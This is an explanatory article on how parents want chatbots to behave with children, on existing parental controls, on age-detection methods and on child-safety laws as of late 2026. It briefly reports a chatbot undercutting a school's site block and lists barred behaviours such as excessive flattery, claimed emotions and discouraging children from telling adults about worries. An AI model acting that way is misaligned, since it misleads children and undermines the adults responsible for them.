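| | The full transcript | 13 |
| | A summary | 8 |

The parents worried most often about the child rather than the chatbot. When a child asked for a really mean joke to use on someone at school, one parent mainly wanted to know what was going on in the child's mind. A refusal would have prevented the joke, but the parent would have learned nothing from it.

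Fourteen parents wanted the chatbot to explain what was wrong with a request, and research on discipline also supports giving children reasons. Some parents objected when the chatbot undercut another adult's rule, as when it suggested that a child who couldn't reach a site blocked at school could wait until she got home.

Parents wanted to control individual conversations, not just turn the whole product on or off. The changes they wanted in the replies varied from one exchange to the next. The information they wanted depended more on the child, and parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often.

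The study can't show how often parents disagree, because the researchers picked exchanges that divided people. Most were about safety or breaking rules, and few were about manners. Driscoll and colleagues also didn't interview any children. A teenager who knows her mother will read the transcript may stop asking about the things that worry her most. Some parents recognised this loss of privacy and still put safety first.

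### What parental controls offer

The available controls are much less precise than the ones these parents described. Driscoll and colleagues' 2025 list includes Google's on/off switch for Gemini, and Apple and Microsoft settings that block their AI features. Amazon's Alexa+ Kids also lets parents limit time and set and monitor content. OpenAI had announced alerts for parents.

These controls mainly determine whether and when a child may talk to a chatbot. Parents had been making little use of the tools they already had. Of the 21 parents in the study whose child had used a chatbot, 10 had neither monitored that use nor changed any settings.

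A parent who wants a chatbot to call older relatives "auntie" and "uncle" needs a different kind of control. Many chatbots can already follow a standing instruction like this, so developers would mostly need to build a simple settings page for families. They would also have to reject some parents' instructions, such as one to discourage a child from talking to her teachers.

Driscoll and colleagues suggest asking for the child's age and the parents' preferences at sign-up. They would make privacy the default and have families agree on who sees what, why and for how long. An alert might lead to a short talk with the child, and closer monitoring would end once the problem had passed. But children may get around these controls. The researchers cite work in which children as young as six were better than chatbots at inventing loopholes.

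### How a model learns that it is talking to a child

A company can ask for the user's age, rely on the account or device, or estimate age from behaviour.

Asking users their age is easy and reveals little else about them, but children can lie. Australia's regulator, eSafety, reviewed Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and found that most relied on the age users gave, according to the CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. eSafety says some of the companies have improved their checks since they received formal notices in October 2025.

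With the second method, a parent enters the child's age once, and the account or device passes it on. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a California law, AB 1043, requires app stores and operating systems to send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. The method fails when a child borrows her mother's tablet or the family shares a kitchen speaker. The youngest bracket also groups four-year-olds with twelve-year-olds, though they need very different replies.

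Age estimation uses clues such as vocabulary and the subjects a user brings up. It works even if users lie about their age, but the company has to analyse their conversations, and some estimates will be wrong.

Even good estimates can produce many of those mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are children, and the system correctly classifies 90% of the children and 90% of the adults. It will identify 90 children and miss 10. It will also label 90 of the 900 adults as children, so half of the people it labels as children will be adults. Requiring stronger evidence before labeling someone a child would mislabel fewer adults but miss more children.

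If the system mistakes an adult for a child, she loses access to lawful material until she proves her age, perhaps with an identity document. A child mistaken for an adult may see sexual or violent material, or get advice that assumes an adult's judgement. A sixteen-year-old who gets replies meant for a nine-year-old may leave for a product with weaker safeguards.

Adults lose little if a chatbot asks politely, gives a reason when it refuses or tells them that they may be wrong, while children could lose more if it doesn't. Developers can therefore build these everyday behaviors into all conversations and use age checks mainly for content and the level of explanation.

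California's newest chatbot law similarly lets a company either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. The state's earlier law, SB 243, imposed the extra duties only if a company "knows" that a user is a minor. ZwillGen points out that the law didn't define what counts as knowing. A company that avoided finding out users' ages might have had fewer duties.

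### Laws and guidance in late 2026

Most rules on children and chatbots cover dangerous content, disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, or emotional dependence. They rarely deal with what a child might learn from how a chatbot behaves.

| Rules | Status | Main concerns | Do they cover the example a model sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Signed September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Content, disclosure, dependence | Partly |
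| Australia, Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force since March 2026 | Content | No |
| Australia, Digital Duty of Care Act | Passed November 2026 | Foreseeable harm, including harmful content | Not directly |
| European Union, AI Act and Digital Services Act | Passed 2024 and 2022 | Disclosure, exploitation of a user's age, safety on platforms | Not directly |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | Passed 2023 | Content | Not directly |
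| China, rules on human-like AI services | Draft published December 2025 | Content, dependence, guardians' consent | Indirectly, through training data |
| UNICEF guidance on AI and children | Not binding | Safety, children's rights and participation | Not directly |

California's Adam's Law comes closest. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. SB 243 had already required companies to have a plan for conversations about suicide and to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if they might otherwise be misled, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows.

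The new law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults for children that only a parent can change. By default, the chatbot can't send push notifications or carry memories from one conversation to another, with some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and over. A child can use it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot that talks with a child from claiming to be conscious or have emotions, expressing romantic interest, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult. The list also includes "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others, both of which bear directly on norms.

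A chatbot that tells a girl mild teasing is fine might not break the second rule, because that rule requires severe harm. Before releasing a new chatbot, companies must assess the risks of physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm to a child, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A chatbot could pass this assessment even if it teaches children to be curt with their grandmothers.

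The law also limits parental authority. If a child seems about to harm herself, the company must alert a linked parent or connect her to a helpline, but it doesn't have to alert a parent if doing so could put her in serious danger.

Australia's codes cover pornography, serious violence, self-harm and disordered eating. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) explains that chatbots that can produce such material and lack proper safeguards must check users' ages, though companies may choose the method and needn't ask for government identification.

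Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. A company can face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its global revenue. Legal academics quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) expect the Act to help people who have been harmed to sue. The lower house also backed an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment could discourage companies from making toys that say "I missed you", but it doesn't address norms of politeness, such as whether a toy should say "please".

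The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way. It also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed, mainly covered search engines and services where users share material with one another, so it applied to only some chatbots.

China's draft is unusual in specifying values, since it asks developers to train on data that reflects "core socialist values". It would also require a guardian's consent before a minor used an AI for emotional companionship. A state that chooses a model's values can shape the example the model sets far more than one that only bans flattery, and this influence is the best reason to worry about giving a state that power.

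According to UNICEF's guidance, as Driscoll and colleagues cite it, children's participation in the decisions is essential when an AI system is meant for them or they use it. Driscoll and colleagues left this participation for later work because some of their sample exchanges were too sensitive to show to children. California's law will require companies to test their controls with children by January 2028, but only to check whether children can find and use the safety features, not to ask them how a chatbot should talk.
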